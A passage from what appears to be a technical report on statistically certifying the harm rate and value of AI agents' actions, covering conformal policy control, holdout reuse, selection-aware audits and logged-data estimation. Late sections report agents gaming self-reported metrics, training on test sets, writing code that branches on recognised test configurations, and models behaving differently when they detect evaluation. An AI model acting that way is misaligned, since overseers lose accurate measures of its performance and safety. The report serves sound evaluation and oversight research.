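| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 37% | 56% | 7% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.6% | 10.1% |

With α = 2%, the search stops at β = 4 and returns β = 2. With 10,000 cases, the imaginary case would have less weight, and β = 4 would pass. The probabilities in step 3 have to be rescaled to add up to 1, so the final likelihood ratio can exceed β. At β = 2, the agent deletes disks five times as often as the reference policy.

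At this cap, the agent accepts every routine proposal, 60% of the unusual ones and 4% of the deletions, and needs 2.5 proposals per action on average. This retry loop is safer than the one around a harm predictor because acceptance depends only on the known action probabilities, so retrying can't select for actions whose harm the predictor misses.

Quantilizers also have a cap, but their bound assumes that the agent favours the harmful actions. Here the calibration data can show otherwise and justify a higher cap.

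### When a safer setting can raise the loss

The search builds on conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. That method tunes a setting, such as the size of a prediction set, until the average loss over the calibration cases and one imaginary worst case is at most α. The tuned setting is at least as cautious as the one the builder would choose if they knew the new case's loss. This is enough for the method's guarantee to hold if extra caution never increases the loss.

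Some losses don't behave this way. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence score of 0.9 and true claims with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. If the builder removes claims scoring below 0.6, a third of the remaining claims are false, but raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only the false claim. The harm rate can also rise and fall as β grows, because the cap changes how often the agent takes each action but not what the action does.

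Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safest setting and require every setting up to the chosen one to pass. This rules out an aggressive setting whose estimate falls below α by chance after a safer one has failed. The procedure still doesn't guarantee α exactly. In general, the bound is α + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss can change with the setting, and ε is how much the chosen setting changes on average when one calibration case is swapped for another. K usually depends on the environment, so the builder may not know it.

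With a cap on the policy, the smoothness condition applies to the agent's own probabilities, and the way the cap works ensures it. Raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most 1%. The bound becomes

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε is now the average relative change in the chosen cap.

The extra term can matter a lot when α is small. If 1% of swaps move the cap from 2 to 4 and the others leave it unchanged, ε is 1%. With α = 2% and B = 1, the bound is almost 3%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but the practical version estimates the largest possible weight from a sample and, when there are several rounds, treats all past policies as one mixture.

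### The experiments

The first experiment tested only the generalized search. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from four medical collections, GPT-4o divided the answers into separate claims, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores. The experiment used 20 limits on the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%. The average share over 25 random data splits stayed at or below the limit in every case. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods did, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the claims against reference answers, so the result depends on its judgments.

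The second experiment applied the cap to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next data point to measure. The three datasets covered robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending, with artificial constraints that made unusual records more likely to be infeasible. The method held violations to the 20% target while reducing prediction error, sometimes to a lower level than without a cap. Each run started with 48 records, of which only about ten were used for calibration. With ten cases, the imaginary worst case alone adds at least 9 percentage points to the estimate, so a tolerance of 2% would have been impossible at the start.

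In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The cap limited this share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. But an infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation, so success at such tolerances is weak evidence that the cap would limit rare and serious harm.

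In another test, on a two-variable problem with a tolerance of 40%, the capped method stayed well below the tolerance, while the same optimizer without the cap exceeded it at all three settings tried. Rewards were comparable or better with the cap.

### Controlling errors among the selected cases

Selective conformal inference starts from a pool of candidates and limits the errors among those it selects. In 2022, Jin and Candès introduced conformal selection, which combines conformal prediction with multiple testing. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected candidates whose outcome falls short of a threshold. For example, an owner with 200 proposed changes could ask for those that save more than $1,000, with an average of at most 10% of the selected changes falling short.

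*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for selecting prediction sets that are informative enough to use. Ordinary coverage fails for the selected sets because a set containing every possible outcome can't miss, so all the misses fall among the other sets. If 100 of 1,000 sets miss and 700 contain every possible outcome, the miss rate among the other 300 is 33%. The method limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of selected sets that miss the outcome.

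An earlier method, InfoSP, builds stricter sets for the cases it selects. With 300 of 1,000 selected and α = 10%, each set gets a miss rate of 3%. Solomon and colleagues instead choose the cases and the sets together. For each case, with P the estimated probability that a set contains the outcome, they find the set with the highest value of

usefulness × P + μ × (P − (1 − α)),

and report it only if this value isn't negative. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, a set may contain at most two, and its usefulness is one divided by its size. If the best pair has P = 95%, the method always reports a set. If the best pair has P = 80%, it reports one only while μ is at most 4. The calibration data determine μ.

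Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, treat cases that arrive one at a time. Their method receives each outcome after the decision on that case and adjusts its threshold only when a case is selected. Over a long run, the share of errors among selected cases approaches the target, even if the data change arbitrarily. Some periods can still have too many errors, so they also study the probability of error for each selected case given the history. Controlling that probability requires assumptions about how the data are generated.

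These targets differ from that of Conformal Policy Control, which limits the average loss of the policy the agent runs. The false coverage rate counts a round with no selections as a round with no errors. An agent that considers one proposal a month, acts in one month out of ten and is wrong every time it acts therefore has a false coverage rate of only 10%. Solomon and colleagues also define a marginal version, which divides expected errors by expected selections. In this example it is 100%, which is the figure an owner needs. Most of these methods also assume a pool of exchangeable candidates, but a search generates its own candidates. The action-conditional sets described earlier have a different target, the miss rate for each action separately.

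### What to check before relying on the guarantee

**The exact guarantee requires known action probabilities.** For a language model, the builder can calculate the probability of a proposed action by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But filters, retries and best-of-N selection also change how often the agent takes an action, so the calculation has to include them. If the builder can only estimate the likelihood ratios, the exact guarantee no longer holds.

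**The reference policy overlaps with the new one.** As with a quantilizer, the new policy can't take actions that the reference policy never takes. If the new policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes, a few calibration cases carry most of the weight. In the cloud example at β = 50, about ten of the 1,000 cases are deletions, and they carry half the weight.

There is a 35% chance that none of ten deletions caused harm. If none did, a plain weighted estimate would put the new policy's harm rate at about 0.6%, although the true rate is 5.6%. The imaginary worst case adds almost 5 percentage points to the estimate, so the search still rejects this cap. A builder should report the effective sample size and the largest share of the weight on any one kind of action.

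**The maximum loss isn't too large.** Suppose an incident can cost $1 million and the owner accepts an average loss of $100 per action. The imaginary case then requires about 10,000 calibration cases, even for the reference policy with no recorded losses. If the largest likelihood ratio is 5, it requires about 50,000.

**The environment is stationary.** The types of server and the effects of each action must stay the same. If they change, for example because the agent deleted the backups, the builder needs new calibration data.

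**The guarantee limits only average harm.** At β = 2, the agent in the example causes harm in 1.5% of its actions but in 10% of its deletions. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can lead to a cap that is too high. Prinster and colleagues contrast this with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it meets the limit. These algorithms protect better against an unlucky dataset, but they are more conservative and can't make an unsafe policy usable by capping it.

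## Using the same calibration data round after round

The guarantees in the previous section assume either that the calibration data had no influence on the agent or that the method accounts for that influence. But builders often measure one version of the agent, change it based on the result, and measure the next version on the same data.

Suppose the calibration records happen to contain unusually few outages on database servers. The builder wrote the first version before looking at the records, so over many possible sets of records the errors in its measured harm rate would average out. Then the builder compares two changes. The one that shrinks more database servers looks safer than it is, so the builder keeps it. The second version reflects a chance pattern in the records, and the builder can't detect the mistake by testing on the same records. By the tenth version, mistakes like this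 may have accumulated over nine rounds.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A statistical guarantee for round ten holds whatever the results of rounds one to nine, provided round ten uses fresh data. But the builder acts on those earlier results, which came from the same data that round ten uses, so the guarantee may not hold.

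This happens even if the servers, the actions and their effects never change. To distinguish the effects of reuse from those of a changed environment, a builder can score the first and tenth versions on new records. If only the tenth does worse than before, reuse is the likely cause. If both do worse by a similar amount, the environment has probably changed or the new cases are harder.

### A majority vote of random guesses

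Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the error can become. They studied machine-learning competitions, in which a public leaderboard scores every submission on the same hidden labels. Suppose there are n = 10,000 holdout cases and their labels are coin flips, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. A competitor proceeds as follows:

1. Submit 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.
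2. Reverse all the answers of every classifier that scored below half. The average score is now 50.4%.
3. For each case, take the majority vote of all 1,000 classifiers.

The best single classifier scores about 51.6%, as expected from the ordinary optimizer's curse with a pool of 1,000. The majority vote scores about 60%, because on a typical case 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 16. That is four votes more than half, or a quarter of a standard deviation. On new cases the majority vote is right 50% of the time. Blum and Hardt's version keeps only the classifiers that scored at least half, which would give about 57% here.

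| Number of queries k | Best single classifier | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

For k classifiers fixed in advance, the largest error grows as √(log k / n). With 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of the truth. The competitor built the majority vote from those scores, so it isn't one of the 1,000 fixed classifiers, and its error grows as √(k / n). Keeping the error constant when going from 100 queries to 10,000 therefore takes about twice as much data for classifiers fixed in advance, and 100 times as much for the majority vote.

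Reusing holdout data can inflate measured accuracy even when nobody intends an attack. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 variables, none related to the labels. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both datasets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This is a common way to build a model, and the classifier's measured accuracy on the holdout data was over 63%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to check the result.

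### How much the answers reveal

The majority vote needs only one bit from each query, which is whether the classifier scored above or below half. After b bits of feedback there are at most 2^b possible histories, so the builder's final agent is one of at most 2^b. With N = 2^b, the earlier bound for the largest of N errors, σ√(2 ln N), becomes σ√(2b ln 2). For b = 1,000 and σ = 0.5 points, the bound is 18.6 points, compared with an actual error of about 10.

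Russo and Zou refined this argument in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (2016). They replace ln N with the mutual information I between the data and the choice, which measures how much the choice reveals about the data:

average error ≤ σ√(2I).

The value of I is at most ln N, and it can be much smaller. If one version of the agent is so much better than the rest that it would win on almost any dataset, knowing that it won tells us almost nothing about this dataset, and the bias is close to zero.

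A full-precision score can reveal far more than one bit. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) calculates how many test configurations are needed to certify the result of a ten-round search that used three. Certifying it to within a tenth of the score's range, with 95% confidence, takes about 530 configurations if each round returns one bit and about 67,000 if each round returns three full-precision numbers.

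### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Both of the best-known remedies let a developer ask many questions while revealing little about the holdout data. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, gives the developer free access to the training data but only indirect access to the holdout data. It has a threshold T, a noise scale s and a budget for the number of times it may reveal a holdout result, and it draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution.

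1. Add noise of scale 2s to T.
2. For each question, such as the harm rate of a new version, compute the answer on the training data and on the holdout data.
3. If the two differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4s, return the training answer.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout answer plus noise of scale s, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

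The noise makes the method differentially private, which means that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any answer. A developer therefore can't learn enough about individual records to fit their random quirks. Questions on which the two datasets agree don't use up any of the budget, so the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

In the experiment with 10,000 unrelated variables, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the variables carried a signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. But those runs used less noise than the proof requires. The theorem's explicit constants imply that answering 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would require about 17 million holdout records.

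Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It releases a new score, rounded to a multiple of a step size, only if a submission beats the best score so far by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of 2 points, a score between 0 and 100% can improve at most about 50 times, which limits the feedback even after thousands of submissions.

This defeats the majority vote because only about seven of 1,000 random classifiers beat all their predecessors, and the competitor learns nothing useful about the rest. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). A version that sets its own step size ranked the 1,785 usable submissions to a real photo-rating competition almost the same way as the ordinary leaderboard did.

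The Ladder reports only the best result so far, which is easier than answering every question accurately. As Dwork and colleagues recount, Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions if the questioner is an adversary who knows the true distribution.

The Ladder's protection also weakens if several parties query it separately and pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that judging versions on several criteria causes a similar problem. An owner who cares about savings, outages and response times may weigh them in many ways, and a version that improves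 nothing under one weighting can be the best under another. The data needed still grow as log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but they grow as √k, the rate for arbitrary adaptive questions, once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

### Choosing among conformal sets

Noise can also protect against the extra errors that come from choosing among prediction sets. Suppose ten conformal predictors each give a set for the saving from one action, and each set misses the true saving 5% of the time. If the builder always uses the narrowest set, the miss rate can reach 50%, because the predictors can miss on different occasions and the narrowest set can be the wrong one each time.

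*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) limits how strongly the choice may depend on the data. Its MinSE rule starts from fixed probabilities, here 10% for each of ten predictors, and can multiply each by at most e^η. It gives the narrowest set as much probability as this limit allows, then the next narrowest, until the probabilities add up to 1. If e^η is 2, it picks each of the five narrowest sets with probability 20% and never picks the other five.

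The rule picks predictor i with probability at most e^η times its fixed probability, whatever the data. The chance that it picks predictor i and that predictor's set is wrong is therefore at most e^η times the fixed probability times α. Adding these bounds over all predictors proves that the miss rate is at most e^η·α.

To get a 5% miss rate after the choice, the builder makes each set with a miss rate of 2.5%. If the builder always takes the narrowest set, the correction is a factor of ten, so each set needs a miss rate of 0.5%. With normal errors and σ = $300, the sets extend $672 on each side in the first case and $842 in the second. The same argument works for the ten policies in the previous section if each has its own valid bound on harm. But it covers only one choice, so a builder who repeats the choice every month on the same data has to account for all the rounds together.

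### Evidence from benchmarks and research agents

Reusing public test sets for years seems to have inflated results less than the theory suggests. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the fall. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

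Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose that successful methods also have short descriptions, and they test this on research agents based on Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds and saw only a validation score. The models' validation scores closely tracked their results on data the agents never saw.

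A second agent then received the training data and a description at most 32 tokens (word fragments) long. Its result was within 5% of the first agent's, or better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Replacing the score with one bit, "improved" or "not improved", left performance as good or slightly better on all eight datasets.

The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The false gains disappeared when a second agent worked from a short description. This check flagged all 38 of those checkpoints and six of the other 64.

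Gallego found failures without any such instruction. Three language models rewrote programs for graphics processors over 10 to 15 rounds, and the search kept a program only if it ran faster on a few test configurations. Of 53 programs that beat the starting version on those configurations, 16 did not beat it on a configuration the search had not used. Gallego attributes two of these failures to hardware limits and the other 14 to overfitting to the test configurations.

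In one case, the program used a fast method only when a parameter equalled 2, which was its value in every test. It ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tests and 0.9 times as fast on the new configuration. The experiment used one type of chip and one run per task and model, so the 30% rate is uncertain.

These results are compatible because the agents received different feedback. Bertran and colleagues' agents got a single number from at least 5,000 hidden examples, while Gallego's models got separate results for each of a few configurations that a program could recognize. Tuning a cloud agent on five sandbox scenarios is closer to Gallego's setup.

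Allouah and Duchi tested a deliberate attack on four language-model benchmarks. They submitted up to 32,768 random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed scores on separate criteria, in 95.2% of trials the final system ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. This fell to 48.5% when the leaderboard revealed only one overall score. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

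Evidence on ordinary agent search is also hard to interpret. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing an agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised its medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming their self-reported metrics. But choosing by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the test set, so these figures probably overstate the loss from choosing by validation score.

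### Automated optimizers and human competitors

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from people, and an automated optimizer may behave differently. A single agent can make hundreds of submissions in one run, while the photo competition had about nine per team. A program that keeps every improvement will also accept and build on a gain of 0.01 points, which people tend to ignore.

The range of possible solutions also matters. Competitors who submit image classifiers usually start from the same few designs, but an agent that writes code can add a branch for each test case it recognizes. Written rules may not prevent this. One of Gallego's tasks forbade fixing the configuration in the code in advance, so the winning program read the configuration at runtime and then branched on it.

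Agents may also take shortcuts that competition rules normally forbid. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), PostTrainBench's developers reported that some agents in their test, which asks agents to improve a small language model, trained the model on the test set.

On the other hand, Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that language-model agents, like people, often rely on familiar, short recipes. An evolutionary search over millions of server settings lacks this tendency, so a builder shouldn't expect it to provide the same protection.

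### A policy for reusing data

Before development starts, the builder should divide the labelled cases into a tuning set for everyday use, a calibration set that only a separate program can read, and a sealed set for one final check. The agent should never see individual calibration cases or a description of them. Gallego also advises against test values that a model could guess, such as standard sizes.

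The log should cover every use of the calibration set, including versions that failed. For each use, it should record:

- the version of the agent and the question;
- the exact answer, with its numerical precision and any breakdown by group;
- every person or program that received the answer;
- the decision that followed.

Threshold changes, early stopping and choices between models all count as uses. Teams that share results should share one budget.

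The number of calibration cases needed depends on the number of possible histories. The table gives the number needed to estimate a rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The rows with a limit on improvements use Bertran and colleagues' one-bit version of the Ladder.

| Permitted use | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One version, fixed in advance | 4,600 |
| 1,000 versions, all fixed in advance | 13,200 |
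| Up to 50 adaptive versions, at most 7 improvements | 27,600 |
| Up to 1,000 adaptive versions, at most 7 improvements | 50,600 |
| 1,000 unrestricted yes-or-no answers | 871,000 |

Limiting the number of improvements saves far more data than limiting the number of versions. A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide for checking a 1% limit on harm, but the same counting method also works for a limit that small. Confirming the limit takes about 300 cases without an incident for one fixed version, and about 2,100 for a version that emerged from 50 adaptive queries with at most seven improvements.

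The builder needs fresh data when the budget runs out, or earlier if someone exposes individual calibration cases to the agent, the gap between tuning and calibration results exceeds the calculated margin, or the environment changes. The builder also needs a new sealed set if the current one's result leads to another change in the agent, because that set has then been used for calibration. The builder can add the used cases to the training data.

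## Testing the actions the agent chooses

Even if a builder uses a sealed set of ordinary cases only once, most of the actions in it are ones the agent would never take. The most direct check is to run the agent as it will be used and measure the true outcomes of its choices. Ma and Zhao propose a selection-aware audit that does this. Applied to the cloud agent, it goes as follows:

1. Draw a fresh pool of N candidates from the source that the agent will use.
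2. Let the agent choose, with the same predictor, filters and retries as in real use.
3. Measure the true outcome of the chosen action. Record a failure if it causes harm or falls short of its estimate by more than a set tolerance.
4. Repeat this for a number of rounds fixed in advance.
5. Calculate the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results.

The audit assumes nothing about the predictor, only that the rounds are independent and resemble future use.

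### How many choices to check

If the agent fails at rate ρ, the probability that n independent choices contain no failure is (1 − ρ)^n. To limit the chance of certifying an agent that fails more often than ρ to δ, the builder needs about (1/ρ)·ln(1/δ) choices without a failure. At 95% confidence, δ is 5% and the builder needs about 3/ρ choices.

A builder who audits random actions instead has to confirm an error rate of about ρ/N, because of the ceiling derived earlier, and that takes on the order of N/ρ evaluations. For a pool of 100 and 95% confidence, the numbers are:

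| Failure rate to certify | Chosen actions, all without failure | Random actions, all without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3 million |

Suppose one candidate action in 5,000 is of a kind that the predictor greatly overrates. A pool of 100 candidates contains such an action about 2% of the time, and the agent then picks it. An audit of 300 random candidates has only a 6% chance of including one, while an audit of 300 actions the agent chose has over a 99% chance.

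A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing the 299-choice test. Checking 628 choices and allowing up to two failures gives the same confidence, and this agent would pass 97% of the time. The builder has to choose one plan before testing, because extending the test after a failure until the result looks acceptable would bias the result.

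### Minimum values and regret

The same audit can certify a minimum value. Ma and Zhao measure the true values of 120 chosen candidates and take the 12th lowest as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future choices will fall below it. In an experiment with 16 combinations of predictor and training data, at most 15% of choices fell below the floor. The conformal bound described earlier, which used the same number of evaluations, failed on up to 99% of chosen candidates.

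Ma and Zhao test whether the agent picked one of the best actions available, which neither a low failure rate nor a high floor shows. In each round, they measure the candidate chosen from a pool of N − 1 and one fresh random candidate. They count how often the fresh candidate is better by more than a tolerance ε. When the agent chooses from a pool of N, the chance that it misses an action better by more than ε is at most N times this rate.

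Because of the factor N, the check needs many evaluations. To certify a 10% limit on such misses with N = 100, the audit must show that the fresh candidate wins at most 0.1% of the time, which takes 2,995 rounds without a win, or 5,990 evaluations. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit design needs at least on the order of N/ρ evaluations for this guarantee. In the worst case, a rare and excellent kind of action is hidden among many kinds that the predictor ranks low, and only real evaluations can find it.

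They also warn that this certificate overstates the risk. It counts every fresh candidate that beats the chosen one, including those the agent would have picked if they had been in the pool. With perfect estimates, no ties and ε = 0, the fresh candidate beats the chosen one once in N rounds, so the bound is 100% even though regret is zero. In one simulated task, the certificate gave 73% for perfect estimates even with a tolerance of 5% of the range. Counting only fresh candidates that the predictor ranks below the chosen one would remove this error without adding any work.

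### Predictions propose, measurements certify

Ma and Zhao use predictions to choose what to try next, and even let a model train on its own predictions. But they use only real evaluations to decide which candidates to rule out, when to stop and what result to report. They prove that conclusions certified this way are correct with the chosen confidence however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor can lead to wasted evaluations.

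Without this rule, a program can treat a model's predictions as evidence that those predictions are correct. Suppose action A saves nothing and action B saves $1,000, but the model predicts the reverse. In every round, the program logs both predictions as if they were measurements. After k rounds, it gives each action's average a margin of error of $1,000/√k. After five rounds the margin is $447, so the program certifies that A saves at least $553 and B at most $447. It has tried neither action, and the log entries agree only because they come from the same model. An agent that counts episodes simulated by a world model as real ones can make the same mistake.

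The certification step may still use predictions if measured outcomes correct them. Conformal bounds and AIPW both do this.

In a search over 1,152 settings for a machine-learning model, using a good surrogate model to predict scores reached the target quality after 94 real evaluations, while random search needed 204. Using a deliberately biased surrogate was worse than random search for most of the run, but the reported values were still real measurements. When the researchers relied on the biased surrogate's predictions without checking them, the predicted score was 0.43 for a setting that actually scored 0.34.

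### What the audit predicts and saves

Ma and Zhao measured the rate at which fresh candidates win and the average regret at N = 100 for each of their 432 fitted surrogates. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 to 0.99 across six combinations of task and training data, compared with the 0.33 to 0.80 given earlier for R². The correlations are this high partly because a very long audit measures nearly the same thing as the final evaluation. With a more practical audit of 120 rounds, they were 0.80 to 0.94, still higher than for R² in all six cases.

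An audited surrogate can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. Random search needs about 100 evaluations to find a neural-network design in the top 1%. When a surrogate screened 100 candidates at a time, about a quarter of its choices were in the top 1%, so finding each one took about four evaluations. This 25-fold reduction leaves out the 200 evaluations used for training and the 120 used for the audit. With those included, the reduction is 6-fold for finding 25 top-1% designs and 14-fold for finding 100. A search that learned from its own measurements would be a stronger baseline than random search, and the surrogate's advantage over it could be smaller.

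The builder gets no such saving when certifying the best item on a fixed list if measuring one item reveals nothing about the others. In a test with noisy measurements of the 1,152 settings, certifying a choice to within 5% of the range took about 480,000 evaluations on average, while an uncertified recommendation took 340.

If a predictor fails its audit, the builder can measure the candidates with the highest estimates and replace those estimates with the measured values. In a simulated task, 50 to 530 of these corrections repaired the predictor, while 6,400 corrections of random candidates did not. The repaired predictor needs a new audit on fresh pools.

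### Estimating from logged data

Sometimes the builder can't run the agent and has only records of what a reference policy did. Inverse probability weighting (IPW), which Bansak and colleagues used to re-evaluate refugee matching, estimates the new policy's average outcome from n records as

(1/n) × sum of w·Y,

where Y is a recorded outcome and w is the likelihood ratio of the recorded action. If the reference policy takes an action with probability P and the new one with probability Q, the action appears in a share P of records and gets weight Q/P. On average it therefore counts with probability Q, as it would under the new policy. Replacing w with w − 1 gives the improvement over the reference policy.

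Suppose the reference policy takes unusual actions 10% of the time and the new policy always does. Routine actions get weight 0 and unusual ones get weight 10. If 1,000 records contain 100 unusual actions, nine of which caused harm, the new policy's estimated harm rate is 9 × 10/1,000 = 9%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 direct trials of the new policy.

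Rare harm is especially hard to estimate this way because the few records with large weights may contain no incident, as with the ten disk deletions in an earlier example. If they contain none and the new policy takes only the kinds of actions they record, the estimated harm rate and the standard error calculated from the records are both zero.

Using logged data also multiplies the number of records needed by N, a factor that the selection-aware audit avoids. If past operators chose at random from pools of 100, collecting 299 choices that match the agent's requires about 30,000 records.

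If every saving is close to $1,000, the plain estimate depends heavily on how many high-weight records happen to be in the sample. AIPW removes most of this variation, because it weights only the gap between each outcome and a prediction of about $1,000.

Both estimates require known action probabilities, overlap between the two policies, and test records that the builder didn't use to train the new policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) shows that the new policy may still use the inputs of the test records, such as the type of server, as long as it doesn't use the recorded actions or outcomes.

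### Choosing a policy whose gain can be verified

A policy may be a real improvement even if the available records are too noisy to confirm it. Inference-aware policy optimization accounts for the later test when choosing a policy. It searches for the best trade-offs between the expected gain and the expected z-score (the gain divided by its standard error). A z-score above about 2 is significant at the 95% level.

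Suppose the records cover 100 steady servers and 100 erratic ones, and a coin flip decided whether to shrink each server. Shrinking gains $100 on average for both kinds, but individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of $200 for steady servers and $1,000 for erratic ones. If outcomes are measured from the midpoint between shrinking and not shrinking, the gains over coin flipping are:

| Policy | Average gain per server | Standard error | Expected z-score |
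|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink every server | $50 | $51 | 1.0 |
| Shrink all steady servers, and erratic ones with probability 60% | $30 | $14 | 2.1 |
| Shrink all steady servers, and erratic ones with probability 52% | $26 | $10 | 2.5 |

For servers where the new policy keeps the reference probability, w − 1 is zero, so they add no noise to the estimated improvement. With only two options, as here, the method moves each probability away from the reference in proportion to the predicted gain divided by the variance of its estimate, stopping at 0 or 1. The resulting policies usually keep some randomness, which reduces the expected gain but improves the chance of proving the gain that remains.

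Bastani and colleagues tried this on data from a trial of 22 text messages that reminded pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. They trained the model on about 475,000 people and tested policies on another 203,000. The model predicted that sending each person the message with the highest estimate would raise vaccinations by 20%. The increase measured with IPW was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. An inference-aware policy had a similar increase that was significant at the 95% level, although the model's forecast for it was also far too high.

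They recommend choosing a single policy before the test. The case study evaluates a range of policies on the same people, so the significance of any policy picked for its result is probably overstated. In their refugee simulations, no policy showed a significant gain when none was possible. When small gains were possible, the inference-aware method could verify them but the ordinary method could not. A policy with a significant average gain can still cause too much harm, so an owner with a firm limit on outages still has to check the harm rate.

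### When testing fails

Some harms are too rare or severe to test for. If the owner accepts losing all customer data at most once in ten million actions, the audit needs about 30 million actions without a loss, which would take 82 years at 1,000 actions a day. A test on live systems can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. The builder can stop the test at the first incident, but if the harm is severe, even one incident is unacceptable.

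Simulators avoid this drawback but have their own errors. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next response, and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For one kind, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

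Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had been perfect. Overall, the forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. If a sandbox for the cloud agent missed harm to the same extent, a certified rate of 1% could mean a true rate of 21%.

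Retraining the predictor invalidates the audit, even with the same method and type of data. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates with the same cautious method and tested whether the true value of each choice fell below its estimate by more than a tolerance. One surrogate did well, but the other fell short by more than the tolerance on 30% of its choices at N = 100.

Drift in the candidates can have a similar effect. If the probability of any group of candidates changes by at most β, the failure rate can rise by up to Nβ, so with N = 100 a change of one percentage point could in theory allow any failure rate. The increase was much smaller in Ma and Zhao's experiments. At most 20% of choices should fall below the certified floor, and the share that did first exceeded this limit when β reached about 20%. A new audit of 120 evaluations restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. The experiments used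 only one benchmark and one kind of drift.

An agent can fail more often when it chooses from a larger pool than the audit used, because the pool is more likely to contain a candidate with a rare, large prediction error. Suppose the predictor greatly overrates one candidate in 10,000, and the agent picks such a candidate whenever it sees one. With 10 candidates per choice, the agent fails 0.1% of the time and has a 74% chance of passing a 299-choice test at a 1% limit. With 1,000 candidates per choice, it fails 9.5% of the time. A smaller pool can also raise the failure rate. Some of Ma and Zhao's surrogates failed most often at moderate pool sizes, so the audit should cover every pool size that the agent will use.

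An agent built on a language model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied. This doesn't prove that the models acted on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness was measured.

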